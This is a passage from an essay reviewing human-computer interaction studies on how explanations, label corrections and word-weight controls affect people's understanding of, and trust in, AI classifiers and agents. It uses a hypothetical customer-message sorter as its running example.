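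The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom without accounting for how few bedrooms there were, so its estimate was far too high. Participants who could see this calculation still stayed closer to the bad estimate than participants who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices typical of the rest of the United States.

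The likely reason is that the model's workings took up people's attention. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared. In the third, participants estimated every price before they encountered the model, and those who saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. An overseer who understands the sorter well may likewise need a prompt to examine the message about the double charge more closely.

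### True explanations and complete ones

An explanation can leave things out or simplify until it is false. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, call an explanation sound to the extent that it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. Suppose Owen reads that the word "login" counted towards the faults folder in a message that went to billing. This explanation is sound but incomplete, because it omits the size of the billing folder, which is why the message went there. If he reads that messages go to whichever folder uses their words most, the explanation is unsound, because folder size also counts.

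Kulesza and colleagues had 17 people listen to songs from a music recommender and read explanations of it on paper. The recommender chose artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs using 100 decision trees (branching sets of yes-or-no questions). The most sound explanations showed some of the actual trees, while the least sound replaced all the trees with one question about a single feature, such as loudness. More complete explanations showed more of the similar listeners, and the most complete also included a flowchart of the whole process.

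The researchers scored people's understanding from 0 to 10 by counting the correct and incorrect things they said about the recommender. Explanations that were both highly sound and highly complete produced three of the four best scores, although the researchers had expected so much information to overwhelm people. Highly sound but incomplete explanations produced some of the worst scores. People who received the actual trees tended to pore over them and looked at other explanations less. People who received complete but oversimplified explanations rated them most worth the effort of reading, but the three people who trusted their explanations least were also in this group. One of them couldn't understand why the explanations kept mentioning loudness.

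Each group had four or five people, so these results are only suggestive, and the scores measured what people said rather than what they could predict. But all 17 people assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they had a full list of what it used. Owen could make a similar mistake by assuming that the sorter responds to a customer's anger.

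### Telling people where the AI fails

An overseer mainly needs to know when to step in, and a company can tell them this directly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people, who spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Each person judged 30 items, either without AI, with a simulated AI's answers, or with those answers plus a warning whenever an item belonged to a type the AI handled badly. A warning might state that the AI was 20% accurate on that type. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only 3 of the 10 difficult ones.

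People who had the AI with warnings did better than people without the AI in the review and bird tasks, but not in the satellite image task. They were not significantly more accurate overall in any of the three tasks than people who had the AI without warnings. The warnings helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People could tell the two apart on their own, did worse when they saw only the AI's answers, and recovered when the answers came with a warning.

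The warnings didn't help people with the fake reviews that the AI handled badly. A review is either fake or genuine, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, choosing the opposite answer would be right 80% of the time. Participants apparently didn't do this. Cabrera and colleagues suggest they didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. If Owen learns that the sorter often misfiles cancellations, he still needs to recognise a cancellation and know where it should go.

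A general warning at the start seems to achieve less. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a study of AI assessments of skin lesions, one group of lay users saw examples of confident and unconfident assessments and learned that blurring, rotating or brightening a picture could change the AI's assessment a great deal. Only in some analyses did this group rate individual assessments differently from people who had seen no examples. Once the researchers accounted for differences such as people's general tendency to trust AI, the warning had no significant effect on overall trust in the system.

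People's trust also did not become better calibrated as they worked through the 15 cases. They never found out which assessments were correct, so they could not discover that they had trusted the wrong ones. In contrast, the workers who learned to predict the picture program got feedback after every practice case.

### Explanations the reader can probe

Suppose the company gives Owen a copy of the sorter that he can try messages on but can't change. He enters "login" and sees it go to billing. He enters "login password", sees it go to faults, and suspects that messages go to billing when they contain little evidence. Like Ruth, he now chooses his own tests and sees what a change does, but his sorter stays the same while he studies it.

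*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared interactive explanations with ones that people could only read. The researchers built an algorithm that sorted university applicants into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept, by adding up weighted scores for facts such as grades and test results. They randomly assigned 199 people to one of five conditions. In the two interactive conditions, people could change an applicant's details and watch the decision update. In the two static conditions, they browsed applicants whose details they couldn't change. One condition of each kind also included a bar chart of how much each fact contributed. A control group saw only a list of the facts the algorithm considered.

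Everyone then answered 12 questions. For some, they predicted the algorithm's decision, and for others, they chose which of several changes would most improve an applicant's chances. Three of the questions involved attributes whose names the researchers had hidden. Most people would guess that better grades help an applicant even if they had learned nothing about the algorithm, but nobody could guess what "Unnamed Attribute 1" does.

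These are the average results that the researchers' statistical model gives for each group:

| What people saw | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive, with contributions | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Interactive, without contributions | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Static, with contributions | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Static, without contributions | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| List of facts only | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Cheng and colleagues report that people who used interactive interfaces answered about two more questions correctly than people who used static ones, and took 4.75 minutes longer. The averages in the table imply smaller differences of 1.5 to 1.8 correct answers and a little over four minutes. The larger figures appear to include the control group among the static readers. The static interface without contributions did not significantly outperform the bare list.

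People could spend as long as they liked, so time may account for much of the benefit. Compared with the control group, each of the four interfaces produced between 0.4 and 0.5 more correct answers for each extra minute people spent. People using the static interfaces might have caught up if they had kept going, or they may have stopped because they had nothing left to try. The questions about which change would help most may also have favored the interactive groups, who had been making such changes.

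Interactivity also raised people's ratings of their own understanding, by about half a point out of 7. The bar charts improved their answers but not their ratings, possibly because the charts made the algorithm look more complicated.

Average trust was almost the same in all five groups, at about 4.5 to 4.7 out of 7. Some participants were uneasy about a machine deciding who gets into university, no matter how well they understood how it worked. The researchers asked only about trust in the algorithm in general, so these ratings don't show whether anyone's trust was better calibrated.

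### Predicting an agent's next move

An agent's overseer has to predict a series of actions. Many agents choose actions by adding up rewards and penalties. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for each step and 3 points for crossing a patch of mud. It will take two extra steps to avoid the mud but not four. Someone who watches it take the short detour and refuse the long one learns that the penalty for mud is larger than the penalty for two steps and smaller than the penalty for four.

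Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, used demonstrations to teach three groups of 68 people about simulated robots. The first group only watched demonstrations. The second also occasionally predicted the robot's route and saw the right answer when they were wrong. The third received extra demonstrations and tests after a mistake, until they got the point right. To keep the comparison fair, Lee matched the groups on the median number of demonstrations and tests.

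Everyone then predicted routes in new settings. Lee scored each prediction by regret, the points the robot would lose by taking the predicted route instead of its best one. Average regret was 0.42 for people who only watched, 0.29 for those who also took tests, and 0.24 for those who received the full course. Only the difference between watching and the full course was statistically significant, and it came mainly from the harder of two tasks, in which the robot could pick up a skateboard to lose fewer points while traveling.

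Lee also compared the full course with a bar chart of the robot's exact rewards and costs, which stayed on the screen during the test. People with the chart had an average regret of 0.66, much worse than the 0.24 of people who took the course, yet they rated their understanding higher, at 4.2 out of 5 against 3.7. The chart gave them everything they needed to calculate the robot's route, but they had never practiced doing it. They also spent less time learning, because they went straight from the chart to a few questions and then the test.

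According to Lee, an earlier study by Sanneman and Shah found the opposite, that showing people the rewards and costs worked best. But the demonstrations in that study didn't come with tests and corrections. Lee suspects that the numbers alone become less useful as the task gets more complex.

The full course improved people's predictions, but not everyone who took it understood the robot's goals accurately. When Lee asked what the robot gained or lost points for in the delivery task, 28 of the 68 people who had taken the course got the direction of the effects wrong. Some of them may have made their predictions by copying the routes they had seen. This could work well in familiar situations but fail in new ones, where an overseer most needs to know what the robot is trying to do.

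In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) used two techniques from school teaching to try to make people think harder about a robot's reasons. One group explained each of their practice predictions in writing. Another saw the robot take a wrong route, explained the mistake and corrected it. A control group only made predictions. Thirty-nine people took a test straight afterwards, and 30 of them took a second test 1 to 1.5 days later.

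Neither technique significantly improved results on either test. According to the abstract, the techniques helped people remember what they had learned, because the average number of correct routes rose between the tests in both of those groups and fell in the control group. But chance could easily have produced these differences. Five of the 13 people who wrote explanations didn't return for the second test, compared with 2 of the 14 in the control group, so those who came back may have been the more committed ones.

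## What people learn by labelling and correcting

When Ruth moves a message to another folder, the sorter changes in several ways, and she sees very few of them. Suppose it has learned from 100 messages of ten words each, 80 in billing and 20 in faults. "Login" appears 8 times in billing and 6 times in faults, so it makes up 1% of the words in billing and 3% of those in faults, as in the earlier example. A message arrives that says only "login". The sorter files it under billing, and Ruth moves it to faults. The next identical message also goes to billing. Ruth moves that one too, and the sorter files the third under faults.

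| Message | When | Billing score | Faults score | Folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "login" | Before any correction | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | Billing |
| "login" | After one correction | 0.0079 | 0.0072 | Billing |
| "login" | After two corrections | 0.0078 | 0.0085 | Faults |
| "app" | Before any correction | 0.0130 | 0.0120 | Billing |
| "app" | After two corrections | 0.0127 | 0.0128 | Faults |

Ruth sees where each message went and whether the next one like it moved. She doesn't see the scores, so she can't tell that her first correction closed about two-thirds of the gap, and she may conclude that it had no effect. She also doesn't see that each correction both made "login" more typical of faults and enlarged the faults folder. The larger folder makes the sorter more likely to put other messages there too. The last two rows show this for "app", which appears 13 times in billing and 12 times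 in faults. A message that says only "app" now goes to faults, although Ruth has never corrected a message containing that word. She will find out only if a customer sends one or she tries it herself.

EluciDebug would show her the words and the folder sizes, which she has to infer when she has only a label or a correction to work with.

### Expecting the system to learn

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to comparing Ruth with Owen. It reports two online experiments with 180 people each. Participants imagined sorting their boss's email and reviewed 20 messages that a program had labelled as hockey or baseball. Half of them saw the three words that most influenced each decision, and half saw no explanation. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected every label, and a third supplied three words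 that the program should use. The program was 76.5% accurate in the first experiment, after learning from 16 emails, and 94.4% accurate in the second, after learning from 200.

Participants then took a short prediction test, which included an email they had already seen the weak program mislabel. The table shows how many people in each group of about 30 expected the program to label it correctly this time.

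| | Gave no feedback | Confirmed or corrected labels | Supplied words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw no explanations | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| Saw explanations | 43% | 86% | 73% |

The program hadn't changed, so the right prediction was that it would make the same mistake again. Of the people who read explanations and gave no feedback, 57% predicted this, compared with 20% of the people who corrected labels without explanations.

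That comparison is unfair to the teachers, though, because the researchers had told them that the program would learn from their feedback after the 20th email, and then never updated it. When the researchers applied each person's feedback after the study, corrected labels raised the weak program's average accuracy by 7.1 percentage points to 83.6%, and suggested words raised it by 9.7 points to 86.2%. Corrected labels thus cut the program's errors by a little under a third, and suggested words by about two-fifths, so a teacher who expected it to fix any given error would still have been wrong more often than right. But the teachers had just labelled the email used in the test, and a program trained on only 16 emails would probably have learned that email once it was given the correct label.

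People who corrected labels also seem to have had a sensible idea of what a label can do. More than 80% of them expected the program to fix the email they had labelled, but only 59% expected it to do better on new emails in general. People who supplied words were significantly more optimistic about new emails than people who gave no feedback, but people who corrected labels were not, in either experiment. In the second experiment, 17 people who had corrected labels described their feedback as inadequate, and some of them wanted to tell the program why it was wrong.

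Participants were much worse at judging how much their corrections would help. Corrected labels improved the weak program by 7.1 points and the strong one by only 0.7, because the strong program had little left to learn. Yet participants expected nearly the same improvement in both experiments, with averages of 5.2 and 5.0 on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). These averages include people who gave no feedback, and a seven-point scale is a crude way to record a tenfold difference. Still, someone in Ruth's position could easily spend a second morning on corrections that barely help and believe the sorter had improved as much as it did on the first.

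The people who gave no feedback often made a more basic mistake. Nobody had promised them an update, but 53% expected the weak program to correct its error. When asked about new emails, 28% of them said the program learns from its own mistakes or had a similar misconception, and only 13% pointed out that it had nothing to learn from. In the second experiment, one participant wrote that "the machine gains consciousness" with experience. Of the people who read explanations, 43% expected a correction, compared with 63% of those who didn't. Explanations may have made this expectation less common, but the groups were so small that the difference could be chance. Some people who seemed to expect a correction may also have forgotten which emails the program got wrong and named the right sport.

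Before Monday, the company should tell both Ruth and Owen whether the sorter is still learning and, if so, from what. Otherwise a prediction test will partly measure their assumptions about updates.

### Does correcting a system make people trust it more?

Smith-Renner and colleagues also asked participants whether they would trust the program to sort their boss's email. With the weak program, both kinds of feedback raised trust and explanations lowered it. Many people who saw explanations complained that the program had picked out the wrong words. With the strong program, neither feedback nor explanations had a clear effect alone, but people who supplied words without seeing explanations trusted it less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanations.

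Explanations made the weak program look worse, and participants' comments suggest they made the strong one look better. An overseer's trust should respond to quality in this way, but feedback raised trust in the weak program even though it hadn't improved.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found the opposite. Their 153 participants looked at 90 pictures, in three rounds of 30, with boxes around what a program had supposedly recognised as human faces. In fact there was no program, and the researchers had placed the boxes themselves, with mistakes in 18 of the pictures. One group deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. They were told that the program would learn from their corrections, and had to wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. The other group only said whether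 the boxes in each picture were right, and believed that their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

Honeycutt and colleagues set the program's apparent accuracy in advance. For some people in each group it rose from 70% to 80% to 90%, for others it fell in the same steps, and for the rest it stayed at 80%. They expected people to trust a program that seemed to respond to their corrections and to distrust one that seemed to ignore them, since people react to human team leaders in much the same way. But people who made corrections trusted the program less than those who didn't, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. They also thought it was less accurate. Both effects were modest, accounting for roughly 4% of the variation in people's accuracy estimates and 5% of the variation in their trust.

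The program was right on 80% of the pictures overall, so in principle we can check which group's estimates were closer to its true accuracy. But the statistical analysis establishes only that the correctors' estimates were lower than the observers'. For example, correcting would have improved people's estimates if the observers averaged 86% and the correctors 79%, but made them worse if the averages were 80% and 73%. The title's claim that feedback reduces trust is well supported, but it doesn't follow that feedback makes trust less calibrated.

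Correcting also had no significant effect on how well people noticed changes. In both groups, people correctly reported whether the program had improved or declined. Correctors whose program improved were more convinced that it had used their feedback properly than correctors whose program stayed the same, even though the improved program had used none of their feedback.

Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting mistakes makes them more memorable. A participant could approve a correct picture at once but had to stop and redraw the boxes on a wrong one. Similarly, Ruth spent the morning glancing past correctly filed messages but had to decide what to do with each misfiled one and click a few times to fix it, so by noon she may remember the sorter as worse than it was.

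### Why the two experiments disagree

The weak email program was right 76.5% of the time and the face program 80% of the time. That difference is too small to explain why correcting raised trust in one experiment and lowered it in the other.

A better explanation is that the researchers asked about different things. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked people whether they *would* trust the program with their boss's email, just after promising them that it was about to learn from their feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues asked people to rate statements such as "The system performs reliably" after the last round, when no more updates were coming. People in the first study could imagine an improved program when they answered, while those in the second were rating the one they had been correcting.

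Another result from the email experiment supports this reading. People who supplied words for the weak program trusted it more than people who gave no feedback, but they rated its ability to tell hockey from baseball lower. These views are consistent if people thought the program was poor but expected their feedback to fix it. The two experiments therefore partly agree on how good the program already was.

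The experiments also differed in effort, since drawing boxes takes more work than choosing between hockey and baseball. In the email experiment, everyone, including the people who gave no feedback, told the researchers the correct label for every message, so all the groups had a similar reason to notice mistakes, and correcting added less work than it did in Honeycutt's experiment. Neither experiment varied the question or the effort separately, so we can't say how much each contributed.

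So asking Ruth a single question about trust could give a misleading answer in either direction. The company could instead ask her to estimate how many of 100 messages the sorter files correctly now and how many it will file correctly after her corrections take effect, then check both estimates.

### When the mistakes come early or late

Ruth's impression may also depend on when she saw the mistakes. If the sorter did badly at nine o'clock and well by noon, she could remain suspicious of it all day. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 713 people. Each participant saw blurred photographs with a box showing where a program, also fictitious, had supposedly found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The researchers treated the box as an explanation because it showed which part of the picture had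 led the program to detect a face.

In the first experiment, everyone saw 40 pictures, and the program's box was right on 60% of them. The mistakes came mostly in the first half for one group, mostly in the second half for another, and evenly throughout for a third. The order made little difference. On difficult pictures with misplaced boxes, the final boxes of people who saw most of the mistakes early overlapped the program's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups, apparently because they had become slightly less willing to follow the program when they were unsure. Their ratings of its accuracy and trustworthiness were almost identical to those of the other groups.

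The second experiment had two sessions. In the first, the box was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. The researchers then told every group that the program had learned from users' feedback. In the second session, the box was right 60% of the time for everyone, and the groups agreed with the program about equally often and rated it similarly. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear about an update. If so, telling Ruth about each update would help her trust match the program's current accuracy. But because every group heard the announcement, the 40 new pictures alone may have been enough to change people's minds.

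People who can't correct an AI may be more influenced by whether they see it succeed or fail first. According to Pesenti and colleagues, an earlier study by Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw an AI succeed early relied on it too much, while those who saw it fail early underestimated it. Participants in that study chose which cases to inspect but couldn't correct the AI's answers. The two studies differ in other ways too, and Pesenti and colleagues had no group that only watched, so the studies don't show that correcting protects people from first impressions.

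### Labelling the cases a system asks about

In many projects the system chooses which cases the teacher labels, usually the ones on which it is least certain. This method, called active learning, reduces the number of labels needed, but it gives the teacher an unrepresentative view of the system. If a sorter handled 95 messages out of 100 easily, Ruth would see only the other five.

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, studied how teachers view a system under these conditions. Their program used facts such as age, occupation and education to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Unlike the email and face programs, it actually learned, retraining after every answer. Each of the 36 participants taught two versions in random order, answering 20 questions for each. The early version had started with two examples, and the late version had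 already learned from about 200.

A third of the participants labelled the cases without seeing the program's predictions. Another third saw each prediction and said whether it was right. The rest also saw a bar chart of the facts that contributed most to each prediction. Afterwards, everyone rated how much they would trust the program in actual use.

| What the teacher saw | Trust in early program (out of 5) | Its accuracy after teaching | Trust in late program (out of 5) | Its accuracy after teaching |
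|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case only | 3.14 | 67.0% | 3.00 | 80.4% |
| The case and the prediction | 2.80 | 64.2% | 2.71 | 80.8% |
| The case, the prediction and an explanation | 2.42 | 64.0% | 2.99 | 80.3% |

The people who only labelled put slightly more trust in a program that was right two-thirds of the time than in one that was right four-fifths of the time. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had no resolution. They had only seen the program ask questions, so they had little basis for judging its accuracy. A contractor who labels a few hundred messages for the company's sorter would be in the same position.

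More surprisingly, seeing the predictions didn't help either. This is probably because the program gave its teachers only cases that were hard for it. As it improved, the cases got harder for the teachers too. Across the three groups, their answers matched the truth 62% to 67% of the time with the early program but only 54% to 59% with the late one. If the late program often looked wrong on these cases, or the teachers couldn't tell whether it was wrong, they couldn't know that it now handled ordinary cases well.

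Only the people who saw explanations trusted the late program more than the early one. They could see that the early program relied on strange reasons, even when they weren't sure of the right answer. Each group had just 12 people, so this result needs replication, and the difference from people who saw only predictions was marginally significant.

People who saw the program's predictions and explanations agreed with the predictions more often than people who only labelled cases (63% against 55% with the early program, and 60% against 48% with the late one). This suggests that the predictions and explanations together influenced people's answers, although the answers were not significantly less accurate. People who saw explanations also enjoyed the task less, rating their satisfaction at about 3.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.1 for people who only labelled. They gave more of the credit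 for the program's performance to their own input, whereas people who only labelled credited the program's ability to learn.

In their written comments, teachers who saw predictions without explanations wrote almost entirely about the facts they thought should matter. Nine of the 12 who saw explanations commented on the facts the program used, and some were surprised, for example, that being divorced could count in someone's favor. But two of them couldn't understand how nearly every fact could point to a high income when the program predicted a low one. They had overlooked the bar for the base rate, which pointed to a low income because most people earn less than $80,000.

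### Trusting a system because one taught it

Teaching an AI can give people a stake in its success, even if correcting it can also make them dwell on its mistakes. In *Teachable Conversational Agents for Crowdwork*, Chhibber, Goh and Law (2022) let an AI that online workers had taught affect the workers' pay, which gave them a reason to reveal how much they trusted it.

Forty workers taught a chatbot named Kai to sort news articles into four topics. They labelled each article with its topic and, when Kai asked, also gave it words that did or didn't fit the topic. Another 40 worked with a Kai that they were told other trustworthy workers had already trained. Everyone could test Kai on new articles. They then received 12 more articles as a bonus task, which paid $0.17 for each correct answer, and could label the articles themselves or hand some or all of them to Kai.

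Of the teachers, 63% (25 people) handed over at least some articles, compared with 47.5% (19 people) of the others, a difference that could be chance. But 11 teachers handed over all 12 articles, compared with 4 of the others, and the share of articles handed over differed clearly between the groups in a statistical analysis. Teachers also rated Kai about half a point higher on a trust questionnaire.

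By the end of the lesson, Kai was as accurate for the teachers as for everyone else. Chhibber and colleagues had simulated its learning, so its accuracy rose with the number of articles covered, no matter how well anyone taught it. A Kai that would end up 90% accurate was 45% accurate halfway through the lesson. The teachers' reasons for delegating suggest that their extra trust came from confidence in their own teaching. One explained, "I think that I taught the agent well". Workers who delegated without having taught Kai tended to mention its accuracy or the time they would save.

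Three other things could each account for part of the difference. First, Kai's manner may have encouraged the teachers. In a sample conversation, it responds to the topic "Science and Technology" by saying it "thought so too", and later praises the teacher's answers. One worker who kept the bonus articles had noticed that Kai seemed only to agree with what it was told. Second, the teachers saw Kai's accuracy rise while the others saw it stay level, and a rising score may be more impressive than a steady one. Third, the researchers had told the teachers that their future pay might depend on how well they taught.

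It's unclear whether the teachers trusted Kai too much. Delegating was a good decision if Kai was better at the task than they were, but Chhibber and colleagues did not compare Kai with the teachers on the bonus articles. The teachers would have been just as confident in their teaching if Kai had learned nothing, so Ruth should check the sorter on new messages before she concludes that it learned from her morning's work.

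Ruth may still have become better at sorting messages herself. In a separate experiment with 100 workers, Chhibber and colleagues compared people who taught Kai with people who followed written instructions to mark the relevant words in articles. Afterwards, both groups sorted more articles without help. The teachers were about 6.6 percentage points more accurate, after adjusting for how well people had done at the start. Teaching had improved their knowledge of news topics, which is different from knowledge of Kai, and an overseer needs both. If a morning of corrections makes Ruth surer of where messages belong, she will catch more of the sorter's errors, even if she can't predict them.

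### Watching corrections take effect

The main reason to expect Ruth to understand the sorter better than Owen is that she sees it respond to her. Most of the experiments so far could not test this, because their systems did not respond to participants' corrections. The email program never changed, the face programs followed a script, and Kai would have improved whatever its teachers said. Participants learned only what it is like to correct a system.

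Musicians who trained their own models could learn from how the models actually responded. *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011) describes how seven composers, 21 students and a professional cellist used the Wekinator, a tool that learns to turn physical gestures into labels or sounds. A user demonstrates a gesture, says what it should produce, trains the model within seconds and tests it with new gestures. On average, students retrained their models about four times per task and tried them out by hand nearly five times.

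Few of the users knew much about machine learning, and the Wekinator included no lessons in it. Ten students still reported learning to give clearer examples. One found it better to tilt a motion sensor all the way than halfway. Some discovered they should provide similar numbers of examples for each outcome, which nobody had taught them in class. Twelve changed their minds about which gestures to use, either because the model couldn't learn the ones they had planned or because it did something unexpected that they liked.

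The cellist trained eight models to recognise different aspects of her bowing, using sensors in the bow, and rated each version of a model from 1 to 10 after playing with it. Fiebrink and colleagues later compared her ratings with cross-validation, a standard automatic check that repeatedly hides part of the training examples, trains on the rest and tests the model on the hidden part. They had enough versions to compare for six of the models. The versions she rated higher also tended to score better in cross-validation for two of those models, but tended to score worse for the other four.

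The cellist was right in those four cases, because the training examples were at fault. In one early version, she had given the wrong label to every example of one bow position. The model learned those labels perfectly, and it scored highly on the automatic check because the hidden examples were mislabelled in the same way. In other versions, she had probably played one kind of stroke mostly on one string, and the model had learned to recognise the string. She found these problems only by playing. After she corrected the examples, all four models reached a rating of 10.

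Ruth could have the same problem. If she moves every message from one angry customer to cancellations, the sorter may learn that customer's favorite phrases instead of what a cancellation looks like. Testing it on messages she has already filed would not reveal this, but testing it on another customer's cancellation might.

The cellist also learned to anticipate one model's mistakes. It often mislabelled three types of stroke, but she noticed that the probabilities it assigned to the possible labels formed a recognisable pattern each time, which simple code could have turned into the right answer. Overseers need this kind of knowledge, but the cellist didn't get it from correcting alone. She also had a display of the model's probabilities, which someone who sees only the final label would not have.

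These observations show what attentive teachers can learn, but not that they learned it by teaching. Fiebrink and colleagues had no comparison group and gave no prediction test. A musician who played with a finished model without changing it, as Owen could try messages on a copy of the sorter, might have found many of the same faults. Unlike Ruth, the musicians could also produce a new test gesture in a second and knew exactly what it was supposed to mean. The composers and students could avoid gestures that the model handled badly, whereas Ruth can't choose what customers write.

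Children can learn from the same cycle. For *Can Children Understand Machine Learning Concepts?* (2019), Hitron, Orlev and colleagues built a platform on which children recorded gestures as examples, checked how well the program recognised new ones and went back to record more. In an earlier experiment, Hitron gave children aged 10 to 12 a stick-like device to train and tested their understanding before and after. They learned basic ideas of machine learning and could apply them to a new context. Hitron recommends that such activities let children repeatedly supply their own examples and test the result. The children in *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (2021), aged 7 to 13, also tested each other's image classifiers, which would be a good way to find faults that a model's own teacher has missed.

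In the experiment with the stick, a hidden person played at least part of the system's role, a method researchers call "Wizard of Oz". The children could still learn that a program needs varied examples, because that is true of learning programs in general. Ruth might likewise end her morning understanding well how sorters learn, without knowing that hers gives so much weight to the size of the billing folder.

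## What people learn by telling a model what should count

When Ruth corrects a label, she tells the sorter where a message belongs but not why. She could also give the reason, for example by making "login" count more towards faults. To do that well, she needs to see which words the sorter already uses, so this kind of teaching usually comes with explanations of the model. Ruth would then be reading explanations, as Owen does, as well as correcting the sorter, and it would be hard to tell which she had learned from.

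### Five days of steering a radio station

In their 2012 music study, Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations before letting them steer the system. The 62 participants used AuPair, an internet radio service with more than 36,000 songs. A listener started a station by naming an artist, then steered it by rating songs, saying that a song was too mellow, or adding guidelines such as a preference for garage rock or a ban on songs from the 1980s.

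Everyone learned how to use the controls. Thirty people, chosen at random, also spent 15 minutes learning how AuPair chose its songs. They learned, for example, that it found similar artists by comparing the words people used to describe them, and that it gave distinctive words more weight. Someone who knows this can work out that "Merseybeat" will steer a station better than "oldies". Everyone then used AuPair at home. On the first and fifth days, they took the same six-question test, which was scored for confidence as well as correctness.

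People who had heard the extra explanation scored higher on both days. Five days of steering did not significantly change either group's average score, but the people without the explanation seem to have become more confident. On the first day, they rated their confidence in their account of how AuPair worked at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for the others. By the fifth day, the ratings were 5.25 and 5.3, so they no longer reflected the gap in test scores.

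The musicians who trained gesture models with the Wekinator seemed to learn much more from practice, but they could test each change immediately. An AuPair listener who asked for more energetic music heard one song at a time and wasn't told why AuPair had picked it, so it was probably hard to tell whether the request had made a difference.

Some listeners did improve their scores over the five days. Those who improved most were more likely to say that adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort. They also tended to be happier with its playlists, though this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Both links were weak, as the change in understanding accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in people's ratings. How well someone understood AuPair at the end did not clearly predict their satisfaction.

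This correlation may arise because people who came to understand AuPair steered it better and so got better music. Alternatively, people who steered it more may have learned more by doing so, or people who happened to like their stations may have paid closer attention. Kulesza and colleagues favor the first interpretation because people who steered more also improved more, but only if they had heard the explanation (a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.01 for everyone else). They argue that if steering itself taught people, the same pattern should appear in both groups.

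I don't think that follows, because an explanation may be what enables people to learn from steering.

Knowing that AuPair compares descriptions of artists lets a listener notice whether a new word changed the station, when they might otherwise hear only a run of good and bad songs. The difference between the two correlations could also be due to chance, since chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in eight in groups of about 30.

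### Raising the weight of one word

EluciDebug, the email sorter introduced earlier, shows its explanations while people teach it. Next to each message, users see a chart of the folder sizes and the words that affected how it was sorted, with the most influential ones in larger type. Another panel lists every word the sorter uses, with a bar for each folder that users can drag up or down.

The sorter is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It estimates how typical a word is of a folder like this:

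P(word | folder) = (n + v) / (N + V)

Here n is the number of times the word appears in the folder's messages, and N is the total number of words in them. The sorter adds v "virtual" occurrences of the word, and V is the sum of v over all words. Each word normally starts with one virtual occurrence, so that a word missing from a folder doesn't reduce the folder's score to zero. Dragging a word's bar up increases v.

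Suppose the company's sorter worked this way. As before, "login" appears 8 times among 800 words in billing and 6 times among 200 words in faults, and billing holds 80% of the messages. We leave out the virtual occurrences that every word starts with to keep the numbers simple. Ruth drags up the faults bar for "login", which adds three virtual occurrences. The word's share of the faults folder rises from 6/200 (3%) to 9/203 (about 4.4%). The folder's score for a message that says only "login" rises from 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.0060 to 0.2 × 0.0443 = 0.0089, which beats billing's 0.0080.

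| Message | When | Billing score | Faults score | Folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "login" | Before the change | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | Billing |
| "login" | After the change | 0.0080 | 0.0089 | Faults |
| "app" | Before the change | 0.0130 | 0.0120 | Billing |
| "app" | After the change | 0.0130 | 0.0118 | Billing |

In the earlier example, Ruth needed two corrected labels to move "login", and those labels also enlarged the faults folder and moved "app" by accident. Changing the weight of "login" directly doesn't affect the folder sizes, so "app" stays where it was. But the new weight applies to every message that contains "login", including a refund request that mentions a login problem in passing.

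A user's change could also lose influence as the folders fill up, because three virtual occurrences matter less among 2,000 words than among 200. EluciDebug prevents this by increasing v as new labels arrive.

### What EluciDebug's users understood

Kulesza and colleagues asked 77 people to spend 30 minutes making a sorter as accurate as possible at separating hockey messages from baseball messages. The sorter started with five labelled messages on each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used the full version of EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, so they could only label messages.

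The test afterwards was about a different sorter, which had learned from just three short messages about swimming and tennis. Participants read those messages, then said where the sorter would put each of 12 new ones and why. Because people could guess the folder, the researchers graded only the reasons, with up to two points for each. People who had used the full version averaged 15.8 out of 24, which is 52% higher than the 10.4 averaged by people who had only labelled. The table breaks the scores down by what decided the folder. (The published parts don't add up exactly to the totals.)

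| What decided the folder | Labels only (out of 8) | Explanations and word controls (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious word, such as the name of the sport | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| A word with no natural link to the sport | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| The size of the folder | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Nearly everyone realised that a sorter would use obvious words. The large difference was in whether people realised it would also use words that a person would ignore but that happened to appear in the messages it had learned from. An overseer who doesn't expect the sorter to use such words will struggle to predict some of its strangest mistakes.

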